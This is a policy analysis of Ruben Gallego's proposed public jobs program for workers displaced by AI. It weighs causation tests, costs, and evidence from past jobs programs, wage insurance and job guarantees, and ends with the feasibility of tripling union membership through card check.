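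The evidence on apprenticeships is encouraging but not conclusive. In a 2012 study of ten states for the Department of Labor, Debbie Reed and colleagues estimated that registered apprentices earned about $6,600 more in the sixth year after enrolling than they otherwise would have. But employers choose their apprentices, and the people they choose might have done well anyway. An apprenticeship also depends on an employer willing to hire a beginner, and the research suggests that employers in occupations exposed to AI are hiring fewer young workers. Apprenticeships would probably expand mostly in trades such as electrical work and nursing support, where AI does less of the job.

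Other Democrats want to put more money into training. *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), from Arizona's other senator, Mark Kelly, describes a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, funded by the companies that profit most from AI. In Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements for the bill, the civil rights leader Al Sharpton says that it would fund job training, "paid work that carries a credential" and a stronger safety net. Paid work with a credential might serve displaced workers better than a plain public job, because the next employer can see what they learned.

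### How would a worker prove that AI was the cause?

For decades, the United States ran a program that based eligibility on why people had lost their jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 and expanded in 1974, helped workers who lost their jobs because of imports or because their employer moved production abroad.

To seek help from the program, a small group of workers, or their union, their employer or a state official, filed a petition with the Department of Labor on behalf of everyone in the affected part of the company. Federal investigators then had 40 days to investigate. They asked the employer about sales, production and imports, and they could ask its customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. If the department certified the group, each worker could apply to the state for benefits. In the program's later years, these included retraining,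 up to 130 weeks of income support (counting ordinary unemployment benefits) and help with moving costs.

The legal test was fairly generous. Trade had to have "contributed importantly" to the job losses, which the law defined as being an important cause, but not necessarily the most important one. Congress could copy this language for AI, so that a worker would not have to show that AI was the main reason for the layoff.

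Evidence would be harder to find than in trade cases. Imports pass through customs and customers know whom they buy from, but a company can adopt software through an ordinary subscription that nobody outside sees. One workable test would compare the amount of work with the number of people doing it. Suppose the insurer with 100 claims handlers dismisses 30 of them. If it still processes as many claims as before, the remaining 70 have become much more productive, and an investigator could check whether the new software is the reason. If claims have fallen by 30 percent, the company has probably just lost customers. If they have fallen by 15 percent, both causes explain part of the layoffs, and the "contributed importantly" standard would let all 30 workers qualify.

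This test would fail in several common situations:

- The layoffs happen at a rival that has lost customers to the insurer. Trade Adjustment Assistance covered some suppliers of companies hurt by trade, but it had no close equivalent for this case.
- A company stops giving work to freelance translators. They have no employer and no layoff date, so there is no group to certify.
- An employer introduces AI and moves the remaining work to the Philippines in the same reorganization.
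- A graduate applies for 200 junior positions that companies have quietly stopped filling.

Employers would also have reasons to hide automation's role in a layoff. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file notice of a mass layoff whether automation contributed to it, and none said yes in the first months. Gallego's robot tax could make employers even less forthcoming, because admitting to automation could raise their taxes, and a worker's claim may depend on that admission. Congress could reduce the conflict by giving investigators access to purchase records and keeping their findings out of tax cases, but then the tax authorities would lose useful evidence.

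Old definitions can also shut out new kinds of work. For years the Department of Labor rejected petitions from software developers whose jobs had moved abroad, saying they did not produce an "article" in the legal sense. The department changed its policy in 2006, after workers repeatedly challenged it in court. A 2027 law that defined AI too precisely could cause similar disputes by 2032.

Voters may more readily accept help that is limited to workers harmed by a technology that benefits everyone else, particularly if AI companies pay for it. Basing eligibility on the cause of a layoff also saves money by keeping enrollment down. But two claims handlers of the same age and skill need the same help whether their employer bought software or lost a contract. I think this objection outweighs the case for the rule in a jobs program, because the value of a public job to a worker depends on how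 hard it is to find other work, not on why they were laid off.

Congress could keep the focus on AI without investigating every layoff. It could admit anyone laid off from an occupation in which AI does much of the work and employment is falling, or anyone who has been out of work for six months. Both rules would admit some people whom AI did not displace, but they would be quick to apply, and the six-month rule would include graduates who have never had a job.

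### What happened to workers under Trade Adjustment Assistance?

Relatively few people used Trade Adjustment Assistance. In the program's last years, the Department of Labor certified groups covering roughly 100,000 workers a year, and many of those workers never enrolled. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied how Chinese imports affected local labor markets. Where imports rose by $1,000 per worker, government transfers of all kinds rose by about $58 per person. Disability insurance rose by about $8, and Trade Adjustment Assistance by only 23 cents. Many people who lost work to imports evidently ended up in programs that were open to them regardless of why they had lost their jobs.

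Congress did not renew the program's authority to certify new workers, which lapsed on July 1, 2022. Workers already certified could keep their benefits, but those who lost jobs to imports afterward could not join the program. If Gallego's program also needed periodic renewal, it could lapse just as AI job losses increased.

Researchers disagree about whether the help worked. In a 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor, Peter Schochet and colleagues compared participants with a matched group of people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Participants worked and earned much less during the first two years, mainly because many were in training. By the fourth year they had almost caught up in employment but still earned about $3,300 a year less than the comparison group. The accompanying cost-benefit analysis estimated a net loss to society of about $54,000 per participant.

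Benjamin Hyman reached a far more favorable result in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Some of the department's investigators approved petitions more readily than others, and chance largely determined which investigator got a case. Hyman could therefore compare similar workers whose cases went to more or less lenient investigators. Using Census records on 300,000 workers, he found that approval raised a worker's total earnings over ten years by about $50,000. Approved workers were also more likely to have a job. The yearly advantage shrank over time, however, and had vanished by the tenth year.

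Hyman's method is better at isolating the program's effect. People who enroll in a long retraining course may have worse prospects than those who go straight back to work, and matching on age, education and past wages cannot fully correct for this. Many participants in Schochet and colleagues' study also had the bad luck to finish training around the start of the Great Recession, and four years may have been too short to see the benefits. But Hyman's result applies to borderline petitions that one investigator would approve and another would reject, and workers in clear-cut cases may have gained more or less.

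Many of the recent bills in Congress on AI job loss focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Retraining can help workers, but slowly, and the gains in Hyman's study lasted less than ten years even though imports mostly threatened a limited set of industries. A claims handler who retrains as a bookkeeper in 2027 may find by the end of the course that AI can do much of that job too. A public job has the advantage of paying from the first day.

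### What would the jobs cost?

No official estimate exists, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose the program employs one million people at $20 an hour for 2,000 hours a year. Each earns $40,000, so wages come to $40 billion. If benefits, supervision and materials add 30 percent, the total is $52 billion a year, or $52,000 per job. The cost rises in direct proportion to the number of people and the hourly wage:

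| People employed all year | $20 an hour, 30% added | $20 an hour, 60% added | $25 an hour, 30% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $5.2 billion | $6.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 500,000 | $26 billion | $32 billion | $32.5 billion |
| 1 million | $52 billion | $64 billion | $65 billion |
| 3 million | $156 billion | $192 billion | $195 billion |
| 10 million | $520 billion | $640 billion | $650 billion |

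The 30 percent figure is probably too low if the jobs include health insurance. On a wage of $40,000, an employer owes about $3,100 in Social Security and Medicare taxes. In 2025 employers paid an average of roughly $7,900 toward health insurance for a single worker, according to the health research organization KFF. Thirty percent of the wage is $12,000, so these two expenses leave about $1,000 a year for supervisors, tools, office space and administration. That might be enough to add a worker at an existing nonprofit, but not for a construction crew. Sixty percent seems more realistic for a mix of the jobs Gallego describes.

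The government would recover some of the money. Social Security and Medicare taxes on $40 billion of wages come to about $6 billion, employer and worker shares combined. Participants would also pay some income tax and stop drawing unemployment benefits, though ending those benefits would save at most $8,320 per person in Arizona, based on the 2022 ceiling. Most of the headline cost would remain, and whether the program was worth it would depend on the value of the child care, repairs and other work.

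The largest uncertainty by far is how many people would enroll, which depends heavily on how AI displacement is defined. At the lower rate, the program would cost about $7 billion a year if it employed only as many people as the 142,393 whose job cuts employers blamed on AI between January and November 2026, and $260 billion if it employed the roughly five million implied by the YouGov survey. With a range this wide, Congress could not budget for the program without first settling who qualifies. Neither figure is a forecast, since many of these people have found other jobs or would not want this one.

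One million jobs could serve two million people a year, at about the same annual cost, if each person stayed for six months. A time limit would therefore help more people, but they would have to look for other work even if the labor market had not recovered. Alternatively, people could stay as long as local unemployment in their occupation remained high.

### A job guarantee, wage insurance and other alternatives

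Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts would offer jobs to people regardless of why they are out of work. On September 17, 2026, she reintroduced a resolution, first proposed in 2021, that calls for an enforceable legal right to a good job for every adult who wants one. Pressley's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026) describes work in child and elder care, public transit, neighborhood improvement and environmental protection, much of which is also on Gallego's list. The federal government would fund the program and local communities would run it. The jobs would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026).

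A job guarantee would help the graduate, the freelance translator and the employee of the insurer's rival, and none of them would have to provide evidence. It would also expand and contract automatically, as more people sought public jobs in a recession and fewer in a boom. The difficulty is its size, because jobs for all 6.9 million people unemployed in November 2026, at $25 an hour plus 30 percent, would cost about $450 billion a year. Many people who already have jobs might apply as well, because the median American wage was less than $24 an hour in 2024. Pressley counts this as a benefit, since low-wage employers would have to raise their pay to keep staff. Some employers would close or automate instead, and the program would then have to employ the people they let go.

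Wage insurance, by contrast, leaves the hiring to private employers. If a displaced worker accepts a new job at lower pay, the government makes up part of the difference for a limited time. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a version for workers aged 50 and over whose new job paid less than $50,000 a year. It covered half of the loss, up to $10,000 over two years. A 55-year-old claims handler whose pay fell from $77,000 to $45,000 would lose $32,000 a year. Half of that is about $1,333 a month, so the worker would reach the cap after about seven and a half months.

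Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied this version in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). They compared workers who were just old enough to qualify when they lost their jobs with workers who were slightly too young. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years, mostly because they spent less time without a job. Hyman, Kovak and Leive calculate that the program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

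The finding may not apply to everyone who loses a job to AI. It concerns workers around the age of 50 in industries that competed with imports, and younger workers might respond differently. A first-time jobseeker has no earlier wage to insure. Most importantly, wage insurance does nothing for someone who cannot find a job at any wage. It suits a labor market like the one in late 2026, when unemployment is low and displaced workers mainly risk a pay cut. A public jobs program becomes more useful as private-sector job openings disappear.

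*Resilient by Design*, a paper published on the economist Ioana Marinescu's website, proposes measures for both situations. Its "AI Adjustment Insurance" would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. Everyone would also receive a small cash payment, funded by a tax on the digital sector, and Congress could increase the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy. The insurance has the same problem of proof as Gallego's program, but wrongly denying a claim would do less harm because the worker would still get the cash.

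| Proposal | Who qualifies | What they receive | Annual cost per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego's jobs program | AI-displaced workers, by a test still to be written | A public service job; pay and duration open | About $52 billion to $64 billion at $20 an hour |
| Ayanna Pressley's job guarantee | Any adult who wants a job | A permanent right to a public job, at $25 an hour or more | About $65 billion or more |
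| Wage insurance, as in Trade Adjustment Assistance | Displaced workers aged 50 and over who take a lower-paid job | Half of the lost pay, up to $10,000 over two years | At most $5 billion on average, before savings |
| AI Adjustment Insurance | Workers displaced by AI | Longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance | Depends on benefit levels |

*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about AI is no reason to delay. That argument is strongest for the cheaper measures. Congress could restore wage insurance and raise the minimum standards for unemployment benefits now, and both would be worthwhile even if AI displaced few people. A large jobs program is harder to justify with unemployment at 4.0 percent. But an agency cannot recruit supervisors and find useful work for a million people in a few weeks, so there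 is a good case for passing the law early, testing the program in a few places and letting it expand automatically if unemployment rises.

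## Did earlier public jobs programs work?

The federal government has run very large public jobs programs twice, in the 1930s and the 1970s, and researchers have since evaluated smaller ones in many countries. Whether they worked depends on the goal. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality says such programs can provide income, productive work and, in some cases, better job prospects afterwards. Suppose a former claims handler spends a year running a food bank's office. She may be better off than on unemployment benefits, and the food bank may serve more families, but she may be no closer to a permanent job when the year ends.

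### The New Deal

The Works Progress Administration (WPA) employed about 8.5 million people between 1935 and 1943. At its peak in late 1938 it employed 3.3 million, a share of the labor force equal to about 10 million people today. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI is eliminating the bottom rung. National service can replace it* gives a combined total of 8 million for the WPA and the Civilian Conservation Corps, which is too low because the Corps enrolled another three million.

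The WPA paid between $19 and $94 a month, depending on skill and region. This was generally more than cash relief but less than private wages, so workers had a reason to leave for private jobs when they could. Even at the program's peak, about two-thirds of unemployed Americans had no WPA job. The WPA usually hired only one person per household, and that person had to qualify for relief, which excluded most married women whose husbands could work. Officials in the South often paid Black workers less, or dismissed them at harvest time so that planters would have cheap labor.

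WPA workers built or repaired about 650,000 miles of roads and more than 100,000 public buildings, many of which Americans still use. Critics at the time complained about slow work and too many men with shovels. They were often right, since the WPA deliberately chose methods that needed a lot of labor. But most of these workers would otherwise have been idle, so even slow work added to the country's output.

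The Civilian Conservation Corps housed young men in camps and employed them to plant trees, build parks and repair Dust Bowl damage. It paid $30 a month, $25 of which went directly to the enrollee's family. Recruits had to be unmarried, unemployed male citizens, and most were between 17 and 25. The Corps ran largely segregated camps and held Black enrollment to about a tenth of the total. Including food, housing and medical care, each place cost about $1,000 a year, or $18,000 in 2022 dollars.

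The best evidence on what happened to these men comes from Aizer, Early and colleagues (2024), in *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program*. They traced about 25,000 enrollees from Colorado and New Mexico through census, military, Social Security and death records. They had no suitable comparison group of men who never joined, so they compared men who stayed longer with men who left sooner. A year in the Corps had no measurable effect on a man's employment or earnings in 1940. Over his lifetime, however, he earned about 5 percent more, and he lived about a year longer. The survival difference appeared only after age 55.

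The comparison could mislead if healthier or more ambitious men stayed longer. Aizer and colleagues found that many men left for arbitrary reasons, and that length of stay was not associated with earlier height, weight or work experience, although it was associated with schooling. They also used data from a randomized trial of Job Corps, a modern program modeled on the Conservation Corps, to estimate how much such differences would matter. The results barely changed, so the long-run gains are probably real.

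These gains do not show that work experience alone raises lifetime earnings. The recruits were poor and often underfed, and a year in the Corps added roughly an inch to their height. They also got some schooling, and many later moved to healthier counties with higher wages. A well-nourished claims handler who took a food bank job would get few of these other benefits.

The study does show how much an evaluation can miss if it ends early. Aizer and colleagues compared the program's value to participants with its net cost to the government. When they counted only short-term effects, each dollar of net cost produced less than a dollar of benefits. Including lifetime earnings raised the figure to $2.50, and adding longer lives and less disability raised it to $6. Even so, they estimate that entering the labor market in the Depression cost a young man about 26 percent of his lifetime income, and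 that a year in the Corps would have restored about a fifth of that loss.

New Deal programs in general had similar short-run effects. According to Aizer and colleagues' summary, Price Fishback's 2017 survey of the research found that the programs reduced deaths and crime and helped people move, but tended not to improve employment.

### The 1970s and the substitution problem

The Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA) of 1973 gave states and local governments federal money for training and public service jobs. The economics blog post *What Do We Know About Subsidized Employment Programs* (Conversable Economist, 2016) reports that CETA had more than 700,000 participants in 1980. Those in public jobs included teachers' aides, clerks and park workers. CETA is a closer model for Gallego's plan than the New Deal in that the work he lists as suitable, such as child care and help for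 nonprofits, resembles what CETA workers did.

CETA's best-known weakness was substitution, in which a local government uses federal money for jobs it would have funded anyway. Suppose a city pays 100 park workers and receives a federal grant for 20 more. If it hires all 20 and keeps its own 100, the grant creates 20 jobs. If it hires the 20 but leaves eight of its own positions vacant, it has 112 park workers, and the grant has created only 12 jobs. The city can spend the savings on something else or cut taxes, but the savings no longer reduce unemployment as Congress intended.

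Substitution raises the cost of each additional job. If *s* is the share of funded jobs that would have existed anyway, the cost of an additional job is the cost of a funded job divided by (1 − *s*). The lower estimate for Gallego's program is $52,000 per funded job. At that price, an additional job costs $65,000 if a fifth of the funded jobs would have existed anyway and $104,000 if half would have.

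Economists disagreed about how common substitution was under CETA. George Johnson and James Tomola used national employment figures to estimate in 1977 that it was low at first but approached 100 percent after about a year and a half. Richard Nathan and colleagues at the Brookings Institution had observers in about 40 local governments judge what officials would have done without the grants, and put substitution at roughly a fifth. Johnson and Tomola's estimate is fragile because they had only a few years of data, and Nathan's observers may have been too willing to believe local officials. The true figure was probably somewhere between the two, and it surely varied a lot. During the 1975 fiscal crisis, for instance, New York City laid off workers and then rehired some of them with CETA money.

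Congress tightened the rules in 1976 and 1978. It directed more of the jobs to poor people who had been out of work for months, favored short projects over regular positions, and limited pay and how long workers could stay. A city could not easily replace an experienced clerk with a beginner on a one-year project, so these rules made substitution harder but probably also made the work less useful. Meanwhile, stories of waste and favoritism had damaged the program's reputation, and the public service jobs ended in 1981.

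In a 1987 review of the CETA evaluations, Burt Barnow found that estimates of the effect on later employment varied widely with the method, though women usually gained more than men. One likely reason is that many of the women were returning to work after years at home, so any recent job made them more attractive to employers. A laid-off claims handler with 15 years of experience already has a recent job to show employers.

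Gallego's program could bring substitution back in a new form. A school district could buy AI software, lay off three clerks, and then rehire them with federal money as AI-displaced workers. Congress could require employers to maintain their own staffing, as it did under CETA, but someone would have to judge whether an employer had left a position vacant because of a normal budget cut or to get a federally paid worker.

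After the 2008 financial crisis, states took a different approach and used a federal emergency fund to subsidize jobs. In four of these programs, 66 percent of the employers were for-profit companies and only 4 percent were public agencies, according to CLASP's *Subsidized Employment Programs* (2022). Subsidizing jobs at private companies avoids substitution by city governments, but a restaurant can just as easily accept a subsidy for a cook it was about to hire.

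### Reviews and randomized trials

The broadest review of modern programs is discouraging about public jobs as a way back to regular work. Card, Kluve and Weber (2015), in *What Works?*, collected 857 estimates from 207 studies of programs for unemployed people around the world. The table gives the average effect on a participant's chance of having a job after the program ended, in percentage points:

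| Type of program | Within a year | One to two years | More than two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +2.0 | +6.6 | +6.7 |
| Help with job search | +1.2 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Subsidized private jobs | +1.1 | +6.2 | +21.1 |
| Public jobs | −3.6 | −1.1 | +0.8 |

The most likely explanation for the poor results is that people with a public job spend less time looking for another one, an effect economists call "lock-in". Training has the same drawback, but people who complete a course have a new skill that can make up for the lost time, while public jobs such as raking leaves often don't teach one.

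The evidence on public jobs is thinner than the size of the review suggests. The averages for public jobs rest on only 32 estimates, and none of the public-jobs estimates came from a randomized trial. Governments often give such jobs to the people with the worst prospects, and if researchers cannot fully correct for this, the programs look worse than they are. Only about three of the public-jobs estimates, including those without a usable employment figure, came from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia or New Zealand. (The large figure for subsidized private jobs is also doubtful. When Card and colleagues followed the same programs over time, they saw no such rise.)

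The United States does have randomized trials of a similar program, the transitional job, which is a temporary subsidized job for someone who struggles to get hired. *Can Subsidized Employment Programs Help Disadvantaged Job Seekers?* (Cummings and Bloom, 2020) covers trials of 13 programs, most of them for groups such as former prisoners and parents who owed child support. Each trial used a lottery to decide who could enter the program, so the people who got in and those who didn't were alike at the start.

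Almost all the programs raised employment and earnings in the first year, but that year included the subsidized jobs themselves, so the results don't show that these programs worked better than the European ones. About half still had an effect in the second year, and four still raised earnings after that. Some also reduced reoffending or increased child support payments. The gains were usually largest for people who had been out of work the longest or had not finished high school.

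Cummings and Bloom think it unlikely that any of the 13 programs saved the government money, although the benefits to society as a whole exceeded the costs in one program and may have in three others. Changes in participants' well-being were similar to those in employment. Conversable Economist (2018) quotes the evaluators of one group of these programs, who concluded that participants felt better, but only temporarily.

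These studies include very little evidence on what the workers produced. If a transitional worker spends six months sorting donations and is then unemployed again, the placement counts as a failure in an evaluation of later employment, even if the charity needed the help. Later employment is a reasonable measure for a program meant to launch careers, but it leaves out much of the value of a program meant to get work done.

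### Guaranteed jobs in Austria and India

An Austrian experiment comes closer to measuring all the effects a public job might have. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service of Lower Austria offered a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The town includes Marienthal, the site of a famous study of mass unemployment in the 1930s. Participants first had about eight weeks of preparation. Some then took subsidized jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise that renovated furniture, looked after gardens and helped elderly residents.

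Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, paired the first 62 participants and randomly chose which member of each pair would start work four months earlier. In February 2021, when only the early group had begun work, its average income was €1,280 a month, compared with €888 in the other group. The early group also reported more activity, more recognition from others and less financial strain. Kasy and Lehner found no clear effect on physical health, anxiety or depression. Only about 40 people answered the survey, so it could have missed modest effects. The main gains were large, though, and most persisted a year later.

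Kasy and Lehner also compared Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of similar towns. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to under 1 percent, and short-term unemployment did not clearly rise. This is fairly good evidence that the program did not eliminate a regular job for every one it created, but a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed. Total unemployment fell by about one point, and roughly three in ten of the comparison towns did at least as well.

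The program was much less successful at moving people into regular jobs. Over three and a half years, participants worked 555 more days than similar people in other towns, but 518 of those days were in subsidized jobs. They spent only 29 more days in unsubsidized jobs and nine more in self-employment.

The Austrian program raised government spending per person by only 28 percent, from €850 to €1,092 a month, because the government saved on benefits. An American program would save less, because Austrians can draw unemployment assistance for years, but most Americans have no unemployment benefits left after nine months out of work.

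India's rural employment guarantee was much larger. It entitled each rural household to 100 days a year of paid manual work, such as digging ponds or building roads. In *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (2023), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a reform in the state of Andhra Pradesh. To reduce theft and delays, the government introduced biometric payment cards across 157 subdistricts in a random order. The experiment therefore compares a well-run program with a badly run one, rather than with no program.

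Earnings in households that used the program rose by 14 percent, and poverty fell by 26 percent. Work outside the program accounted for 86 percent of the extra income. Once people could rely on paid public work, they could refuse very low wages, and private employers had to offer more. Private employment did not fall, as Kasy and Lehner note in their summary of the study. Economists would expect wages to rise without job losses where a few landowners do most of the hiring and can hold wages down.

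Some American employers have similar power over wages, but Gallego's program would probably do much less to weaken it. Almost any rural worker in Andhra Pradesh could threaten to leave for the public job. Gallego's jobs would be only for people whom AI had already displaced, so a warehouse worker in Phoenix could not make that threat. An effect like India's would require something closer to Ayanna Pressley's job guarantee. The value of the Indian public works is also uncertain, since the researchers attribute the gains mainly to workers' stronger position rather than to better roads or irrigation.

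### Would the results apply to office workers?

Most participants in these programs were poor or long out of work, and the largest American programs ran when unemployment was high, according to MDRC's *Subsidized Employment*. Workers displaced by AI may be quite different, since many will have degrees, savings and long work histories. With unemployment low, they also have many more employers to turn to than a factory worker did in 1938.

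This matters because people in public jobs give up more when other jobs are available. Card and colleagues found that programs for the unemployed generally have larger effects when the economy is growing slowly, though they could not say why. In the American trials, the people employers were least likely to hire gained the most. An employer may take a year at the food bank as evidence that a former prisoner is reliable, but would learn little from it about an experienced claims handler.

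A bigger difference is that some occupations may not recover. In an ordinary recession, a public job can support someone until their old employer hires again. If AI permanently reduces the need for claims handlers, those jobs may not come back, and the worker needs to get into another occupation. A public job in elder care or an apprenticeship in building repair might help with that. Office work at a nonprofit probably would not, even though it is the work a claims handler could do best on the first day.

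In 1938 the WPA, a New Deal agency, started the Mathematical Tables Project in New York. It employed about 450 people, many of them former clerks, to calculate tables of mathematical functions by hand. Scientists and engineers used the tables for years, so the project was a good use of idle office workers. Electronic computers later took over the calculations. A similar project today would have a shorter useful life, since AI can already do much of the desk work it might give displaced office workers. The program would have to concentrate on work that must be done in person, which many of these workers have never done and may not want to do.

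Young graduates may be a better fit. They have no work history, so a public job could help them more than it would help a claims handler. Aizer and colleagues found that the youngest recruits benefited most from the Conservation Corps. But those recruits had less than nine years of schooling on average, and much of their gain came from better health, so the comparison with graduates is loose.

### The arguments for and against

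The best argument for Gallego's program is that private hiring may not recover on its own. If AI becomes able to do most office work within a few years, neither retraining for another office job nor wage insurance will help much. Representative Greg Casar argues in The American Prospect that the government should create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. The evidence gives this idea some support. Public jobs reliably provide income and can produce things of lasting value, and in Marienthal they also gave people structure and recognition that benefits alone had not. If private hiring did not recover, it would matter much less that few participants move on to private jobs.

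The best argument against public jobs is that the economy they are meant for does not exist yet, and in the present one they can keep people out of private jobs. A claims handler who would find a job paying $45,000 a year after six months of searching would earn $22,500 in that year. If she instead takes a public job at $40,000 for the full year and stops looking, she earns $17,500 more, but the government spends at least $52,000 and an employer who needs her cannot hire her. If she would have been out of work all year, the same spending raises her earnings by the full $40,000.

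Attractive public jobs can also change which jobs people look for. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of research on work and AI, describes how the Gulf states long guaranteed their citizens government jobs with good pay and light workloads. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private employees, but many young people in the region stay unemployed while they wait for a government job. Gallego's jobs could have a similar effect on customer service workers, who earn little more than $20 an hour.

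The argument against a large program is stronger now, but it would become much weaker if many displaced office workers began to stay unemployed for a year or more. A waiting period would let the program respond to that change without a new law. In Marienthal, people had to be out of work for nine months before they qualified, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that they searched less while they waited. Short-term unemployed people in the town found work faster than those in the comparison towns. With a similar rule, most displaced claims handlers would find private work before they could enroll, and the public jobs would go to those who had looked for work and not found it.

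## Could union membership triple by 2035?

In 2025, 14.7 million of the 146.7 million employees in the United States, or 10.0 percent, were union members, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). The rate was 5.9 percent in the private sector and 32.9 percent in government. In 1983, the first year with comparable data, the overall rate was 20.1 percent.

The overall rate rose from 9.9 percent in 2024, but the private-sector rate did not change, and the bureau has no October data because of a government shutdown. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group critical of unions, sees no evidence of a revival in these numbers, and so far that seems right.

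Gallego's October target, as Reason quotes it, appears to refer to the overall unionization rate, and the timing supports this reading. In July 2026, between Gallego's memo and the full plan, Shierholz, McNicholas and colleagues (2026) argued in *The case for tripling union membership* for raising that rate from 10 to 30 percent. They work at the Economic Policy Institute, a progressive think tank that unions help to fund, and Gallego may well have taken the number from them.

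### How many new members would that take?

Union density would have to grow by about 13 percent a year to triple in the nine years from 2026 to 2035. It would rise from 10.0 to 11.3 percent in the first year and to 12.8 percent in the second. If employment stayed at its 2025 level, unions would need 44 million members, 29.3 million more than they have. At that growth rate, they would gain 1.9 million members in the first year and about 5 million in the last. If employment grew by half a percent a year, they would need 46 million members.

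Most private-sector workers who form a union do so through an election run by the federal National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). Unions gained 65,542 workers this way in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unionizing Set to Fall Due to Economic, Political Headwinds* (2026). The table compares that number with three possible goals, including the lower one Gallego (2026) set in June in *Middle Class Jobs Plan Memo*. In these calculations, employment stays at its 2025 level and government membership changes only under the last goal.

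| Goal for 2035 | Total members needed | New members needed | Average per year | Multiple of 2025 election gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double private-sector density (June memo) | 22.1 million | 7.4 million | 0.8 million | 13 |
| Triple private-sector density | 29.5 million | 14.8 million | 1.6 million | 25 |
| Triple overall density (October plan) | 44.0 million | 29.3 million | 3.3 million | 50 |

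At the 2025 pace, nine years of union elections would add about 590,000 workers, or 0.4 percent of the workforce. The 2025 pace was slow, partly because the NLRB lacked enough members to decide cases for most of the year. LRI, a consultancy that advises employers on unions, counts 106,857 workers added through elections in 2024, but unions would need about 30 times that many each year to triple their membership by 2035.

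The 2026 figures show no recovery. LRI's *Q2 2026 NLRB Data* (2026) reports 3 percent fewer elections in the first half of the year, with fewer workers involved. In June, the NLRB closed 116 elections that workers or unions had requested. These had 7,802 eligible voters, an average of 67 per workplace, and unions won 76.5 percent of them (NLRB, 2026). At that average size, unions would have to win about 48,000 elections a year, or more than 130 a day, to gain 3.3 million workers annually.

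Unions also gain members outside of elections. Government employees organize under separate laws, some companies recognize a union without a vote, and unionized employers hire new people who then join. Total membership rose by about 410,000 between 2024 and 2025, although some of this may be survey error. That is far more than elections alone produced, but only an eighth of the average yearly gain Gallego needs.

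Unions also have to replace the members they lose. As the Economic Policy Institute points out, new businesses do not automatically start with the same share of union workers as old ones. If a unionized insurer closes and a nonunion startup takes over its customers, the share of workers in unions falls even though no one voted against a union.

Unionizing every government worker wouldn't triple membership either. The share of private-sector workers in unions would still have to reach about 17.5 percent, three times its present level.

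Union density is especially low in the office industries where AI can do much of the work. It is 0.8 percent in finance, 1.2 percent in insurance and 1.3 percent in professional and technical services. It is 4.7 percent among employees aged 16 to 24, who have the most trouble finding work in occupations exposed to AI. Labor Notes' *Unions Held the Line in 2025 Membership Numbers* finds that the largest recent private-sector gains were in construction and health care. Unions could therefore grow a lot without reaching many of the workers AI is most likely to displace.

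### How a workplace unionizes today

Suppose the insurer's 100 claims handlers want a union. The usual process has seven steps:

1. The workers contact an existing union or form their own, and ask colleagues to sign authorization cards. Federal law forbids the insurer to dismiss anyone for this.
2. Once 30 of the 100 have signed, the union can ask the NLRB for an election. Organizers usually wait until well over half have signed, because support tends to drop during a campaign.
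3. The insurer and the union agree on who can vote. If they can't agree, the NLRB's regional office decides.
4. Both sides campaign, typically for several weeks. The insurer can hire consultants and argue against the union at work.
5. The workers vote by secret ballot. The union needs a majority of the votes cast, so if 80 people vote, 41 are enough.
6. If the union wins, the NLRB certifies it and the insurer has to negotiate in good faith. But the insurer doesn't have to agree to anything, and a first contract often takes more than a year.
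7. Each worker decides whether to join. The contract applies to all 100 either way.

The union can skip the election if more than half of the workers sign cards and the insurer agrees to recognize it. Most employers refuse, but the NLRB's 2023 *Cemex* decision made refusing riskier. When a union with majority support demands recognition, the employer now has to recognize it or promptly request an election. If the employer then breaks the law seriously enough to spoil the vote, the NLRB can order it to bargain without another vote.

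*Cemex* was still the NLRB's rule at the start of 2026. Employers filed 237 election requests in the 2025 fiscal year, more than they used to before the decision, according to the National Law Review's *Three Takeaways from the NLRB's FY 2025 Petition Statistics* (2026). The rule's future is doubtful, however, because employers have challenged it in several federal appeals courts and President Trump's appointees gained a majority on the NLRB around the beginning of 2026.

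### Card check

Under Gallego's plan, the NLRB would automatically certify a union once more than half of the workers had signed cards, a procedure called card check. The claims handlers would need 51 signatures, and the insurer could no longer insist on a vote. This would remove steps 3 to 5, except for the question of who belongs to the group.

Canada provides the best evidence on how card check affects union success, because some provinces have required votes while others accepted cards. Susan Johnson compared nine provinces between 1978 and 1996 and estimated in 2002 that compulsory votes reduced unions' success rate by about 9 percentage points. Chris Riddell's 2004 study covers British Columbia, which replaced card check with votes in 1984 and restored card check in 1993. Success rates fell by about 19 points under voting and rose by a similar amount afterward. The reversal makes it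 unlikely that the fall was just part of a general decline in unions.

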